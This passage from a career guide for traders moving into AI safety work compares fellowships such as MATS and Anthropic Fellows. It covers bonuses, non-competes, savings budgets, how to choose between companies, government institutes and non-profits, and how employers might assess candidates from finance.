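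| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in mid-2026, or about $67,000 in total | Fluent Python; no PhD, papers or machine-learning experience needed | Not given in its calls for applications |
| Astra, empirical stream | 6 months | $8,400 a month, or about $50,000 in total | Strong Python; basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety | Not given in its call for applications |

MATS closed applications for its winter programme on 6 September and will make offers in November for a January start. Anthropic accepts applications all year, with a deadline of 18 October for its January group. For its mid-2026 groups, Anthropic required fellows to have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and said it couldn't sponsor visas. Constellation's Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream helps with some American visas, and MATS covers the cost of one. A trader whose visa depends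 on their employer should check a programme's visa rules before resigning.

MATS doesn't require machine-learning experience, but MATS (2026) describes its ideal applicant as someone who has done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, or has worked on policy. It also expects about as much knowledge of AI safety as people gain from an introductory course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. Ninety hours is enough to complete the course but not to gain the research experience. A trader with a doctorate already has that experience. MATS also encourages people who don't meet every criterion to apply.

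Applications can take longer than the forms suggest. The unsuccessful applicant yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* having spent 22 hours on MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors and 5 on tests. At a 5.7% acceptance rate, that is worthwhile if a place is worth more than about 390 hours of the applicant's time. The 390-hour figure is too high, because people who fail at an early stage spend fewer hours. yeedrag also found that most fellowships ask similar questions, so applicants can reuse much of a careful MATS application.

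Someone who isn't ready for these programmes can try a less advanced one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts MATS, Anthropic Fellows and Astra in the most advanced group and suggests programmes such as SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Pivotal for a first research project, although its writer calls the grouping "somewhat vibes based". SPAR is remote and part-time, which suits a person who is still trading. Pivotal, a nine-week programme in London, typically accepts only about 3% of applicants, but its main application form takes most people under an hour.

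All these programmes report good results. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first group have safety jobs. The programmes are very selective, so many fellows would probably have found such jobs anyway. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports an optional survey of 123 former fellows, most of whom work at safety organisations. They mainly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV rather than skills. That help may still be valuable to traders, who tend to lack contacts in the field more than general ability.

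### Leave, and criteria for the decision

Unpaid leave is the safest way to do a trial, because the trader can go back without applying for a new job. If the firm refuses, the trader should try to get a place in a program before resigning. MATS, for example, starts more than four months after its application deadline, and a trader who has already resigned would have to live on savings while waiting.

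About three quarters of MATS fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so the trial could last 9 to 15 months in total. Returning to finance may get harder after about a year, so it makes sense for a trader to decide on a long extension separately from the original trial.

Before the trial starts, the trader should write down what would make them stay. For example, they might stay if they have finished a piece of work that others can read, at least two researchers would hire them, and they would happily do the work for another year at half their trading pay. They should also set a date for the decision and show the list to someone who will hold them to it.

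The criteria should mostly concern the trader's own work. News like the Hugging Face attack, which persuaded the trader who joined MATS to leave finance, can be a good reason to think the problem is more urgent, but it isn't evidence of whether a trader is good at working on it. The months that trader had already spent in the programme were better evidence of that.

### Bonuses, deferred pay and non-competition agreements

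Much of a trader's pay comes as a yearly bonus, often paid in the first few months of the following year. A trader who resigns before the payment date may get no bonus for the year they just worked. Some firms also defer part of each bonus to later years and may keep it if the trader leaves before then.

Suppose a firm awards a trader $120,000 every February for the previous year's work. It pays half at once, a quarter a year later and the last quarter a year after that. A trader who leaves in December of their third year loses that year's $120,000 bonus and $90,000 from earlier ones. If they wait until March, they collect $120,000 but still lose $90,000. The firm will owe them $90,000 again every March after that, so a trader who waits until they are owed nothing will never leave.

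Waiting three months for a $120,000 bonus is usually worthwhile, but waiting another year isn't always. MATS's winter programme begins on 19 January, before many traders have received their bonuses, while its summer programme begins in June. Before accepting a place, the trader should ask the firm in writing whether someone on leave still gets all or part of their bonus.

Non-compete agreements rarely prevent a move to an AI organisation, because AI organisations don't usually compete with trading firms. Trading firms have sometimes sued people who left for rivals, but are unlikely to sue those who join AI companies, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives. California, where most of the big AI companies are based, also largely prohibits these agreements.

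The wording of a non-compete clause still matters, because AI companies increasingly sell to financial firms. A trader who joins an AI company to build tools for investors is more likely to breach the clause than one who leaves to test models for dangerous abilities. Both must still keep the old firm's secrets, and a separate clause may stop a founder from recruiting former colleagues. A lawyer should read the contract before the trader resigns.

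Noncompete agreements can also affect a trader who wants to return to finance. A trader may be barred from joining a rival for a year, but that restriction would expire during a year in AI safety. Some firms pay people while the restriction lasts. If the contract allows other work, this money could fund most of a trial of safety work.

### A budget after three years

The more modestly paid trader from the earlier example earns $200,000, $233,000 and $267,000 in their first three years. Suppose they pay 35% tax on whatever they don't donate and spend $80,000 a year. After leaving, they cut their spending to $6,000 a month, including health insurance.

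| | Donates nothing | Donates 10% | Donates 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay over three years | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Donations | $0 | $70,000 | $280,000 |
| Tax | $245,000 | $220,500 | $147,000 |
| Living costs | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Savings | $215,000 | $169,500 | $33,000 |
| Months they could live on savings | 36 | 28 | 5.5 |

Suppose the trader resigns, waits two months for MATS to begin, spends three months in the program and then five looking for work. The stipend and free housing should roughly cover the time at MATS. The other seven months cost $42,000, and moving might add $8,000, so the attempt costs about $50,000. The trader who donated 10% would still have about 20 months' living costs left. The one who donated 40% would run out of money before finding a job.

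Someone who plans to switch should therefore save enough for the attempt before donating heavily. This conflicts only slightly with the reasons for giving early, since the most generous donor would have needed to keep only a small part of the $280,000.

A safety job paying $150,000 would cut the trader's pay by $117,000, or 44%. After 35% tax it would leave $97,500, enough to cover living costs of $72,000. For the better-paid trader in the earlier example, who earns $600,000 in year three, the cut is $450,000. They could live on the new salary just as comfortably if their spending had not risen with their pay. A trader who intends to leave should set a spending level early and not raise it with each bonus.

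Not every safety job requires such a large pay cut. 80,000 Hours says even small organisations and non-profits pay competitively to attract good technical researchers, though it guesses that universities pay less. Its benchmark is the median pay of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, but its figure of $222,000 is from 2020 and well out of date. Anthropic's fellowship pays at an annual rate of about $200,000, the same as this trader's first year in finance, but only for four months.

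### A company, a government institute or a non-profit

People leaving trading should choose the kind of work before the employer, because some work can be done in only one place. Those who want to change how an AI company trains its models will probably need to work there, since outsiders seldom see the training data or the unfinished model. AI companies also have the most computing power. However, their staff may not be free to publish what they find, and many hold shares in the company whose models they are judging.

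A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suits people who want to test models for the public and advise officials. They may get access to models that most outsiders can't use, and their results can influence rules that apply to every company. Pay is usually lower than at an AI company, and a new government can change the work. Nationality rules and security checks may exclude some applicants and delay others for months, so a trader is better off applying while still employed.

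A non-profit is usually the best place to criticise companies openly or work on a problem with no commercial value. A small one may give a newcomer much more responsibility in the first year than a large company would, but it may have only a year's funding and nobody with time to train new staff. A former trader with savings can take the financial risk more easily than most people, but still needs someone to learn from.

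Location also narrows the options, because most technical jobs are in the Bay Area or London. When a person has a choice, 80,000 Hours thinks personal fit matters more than the type of role. Someone who learns best from experienced colleagues may do better to spend two years at a company first, even if they eventually want to start a non-profit.

### Checking that a company job is safety work

Job titles are an unreliable guide to whether a role contributes to AI safety. 80,000 Hours notes that a lot of useful research isn't labelled as safety, and a team with "safety" in its name may spend most of its time on problems that the company would pay to solve anyway. For example, one safety engineer might build a test that can stop the release of a dangerous model, while another makes a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, which helps customers but does little to prevent a catastrophe.

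The applicant can ask the future manager what the team finished in the past six months, who used it, and what the company did differently as a result. They should also ask when the team last delayed or changed a release, whether it can publish unwelcome findings, and how often its members move to product work before a launch. A manager may have to keep some details secret but should be able to describe at least one real case. Someone who recently left the team will often answer more frankly.

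It also helps to ask whether the company would pay for the work if nobody there cared about catastrophic risk. If so, it will probably fill the job just as well without the applicant. Commercially useful safety work can still be worthwhile, since a method that protects customers can also protect the public. But a trader who gives up money to work on safety has good reason to look for work that might not get done otherwise.

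The answers can change after a trader joins, so the trader could write a one-page description of the job on the first day and compare it with their calendar every six months.

### When to go back

Rejections from training programmes are weak evidence that the move is failing. An average applicant to six programmes with MATS's summer 2026 acceptance rate would have a 70% chance of getting no offers, if the decisions were independent. Rejections at a late stage are more informative. About 24% of the applicants whom MATS mentors invited to a work test or interview got an offer, so an average applicant at that stage would have about a one in three chance of being rejected four times in a row, and about a one in nine chance of being rejected eight times in a row.

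Researchers' opinions of the trader's work are better evidence. It is a bad sign if a mentor praises the trader's effort but wouldn't hire them, or if after six months the trader still needs someone else to choose every next step. MATS warns away people who want tightly defined tasks with clear answers, and some traders will miss such tasks a great deal. It is also a bad sign if the trader keeps choosing work that gives a quick score, or if their job has drifted into ordinary product work and the manager won't change it.

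A second fellowship is not necessarily a failure. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 11% of the 647 former fellows did another. But someone who has finished two and has no job offer, no collaborator who wants to continue and less than six months' savings should probably stop doing fellowships. They should start looking for work before the money runs out, because a desperate applicant is more likely to accept a poor job.

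A trader considering a return to finance knows much more about whether to donate or do direct work than they did before the move. They can ask a mentor or prospective employer how large a yearly donation would make up for losing them. If it's $50,000 and the trader could donate $107,000 a year (40% of $267,000), going back is probably the better choice. If it's $300,000, it probably isn't. The trial also makes them a better donor, since they now know which groups do good work and lack money. If they go back, they should set up the donations in the first month, before they get used to keeping the whole salary.

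### What a trading career tells an employer

Relevant experience is usually a poor guide to how well someone will do a job, although employers often treat it as a safe one. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2019) combined 81 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.06 between people's experience before joining an employer and their later performance there. Experience therefore accounted for less than 1% of the differences in performance.

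Many of the studies used crude measures such as years of work or number of previous jobs, so the result doesn't show that everything on a CV is irrelevant. Employers may also hire inexperienced people only when they are impressive in other ways, which would hide some of the value of experience. But an employer shouldn't assume that a trader with six years' experience will do better than one with three.

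Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, compared other methods of choosing staff. They concluded that earlier reviews had overstated the accuracy of many of them by overcorrecting for the fact that employers see results only for the people they hire. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers use a common scoring guide, had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation in performance unexplained, so an employer should combine methods and expect some mistakes.

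MATS has had similar difficulty. Its *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three groups of 55 to 67 fellows. Together, all the measures taken at the application stage explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Mentors only rated admitted applicants, so the test may still be useful for spotting people who would have struggled.

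Employers should be especially careful with timed tests when a candidate comes from finance. Trading firms select for quick problem-solving, so most former traders will do well on such a test, and employers will learn little from the scores about whether a candidate can spend months on a badly defined question.

Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative backgrounds", and MATS lists mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies, but neither names finance. Anthropic also says it cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials", and an employer can best judge that ability by watching the candidate do some research.

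### A short assessment for candidates from finance

The employer could pay the candidate $600 for a six-hour task that resembles the job. For a research job, it might send a short report claiming that a new probe detects deception, along with the data. The report's writer tried 40 versions of the probe but mentions this only in an appendix, and some of the answers labelled deceptive are role play. The candidate would advise a company on whether to use the probe and explain what they would do next with $10,000.

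A good quantitative trader should notice the 40 versions. The problem with the labels is harder to find, because it requires reading the answers and thinking about what deception means. After three hours, the employer sends a new result that contradicts part of the report and sees whether the candidate changes their advice. Two people should score the work separately, using a guide they wrote beforehand and without knowing where the candidate used to work. For a grantmaking job, the candidate could instead compare three real proposals whose results the employer already knows.

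The interview should then test how the candidate handles slow or missing feedback. Every candidate for the job should get the same questions.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which important decision of yours never had a clear result, and how did you judge it? | Describes what they knew at the time and asked others to check | Can't think of one, or judges every decision by profit |
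| What is the longest you have worked without knowing whether it was useful? | Set smaller tests along the way and can say why they continued or stopped | Switched to something with quicker results and never asked whether it mattered less |
| Half the experts here think your project is useless. What do you do this week? | Finds out what evidence would change each side's mind | Dismisses the critics, or gives up at once |
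| When did someone stop you from doing something you were sure was right? | Explains the other person's reasons fairly | Still treats the person as an obstacle |

Candidates can rehearse good answers, so the employer should also speak to two or three former colleagues, including someone junior to the candidate. The most useful questions concern losses. What did the candidate do on the day of their worst loss, and whom did they tell first? Did they cut the position when the limit required it, or argue for more time? Did they ever blame a junior colleague for their own decision? The employer doesn't need to know how much money the candidate lost or what the strategy was, and should say so at the start, because a former colleague worried about revealing secrets will say very little.
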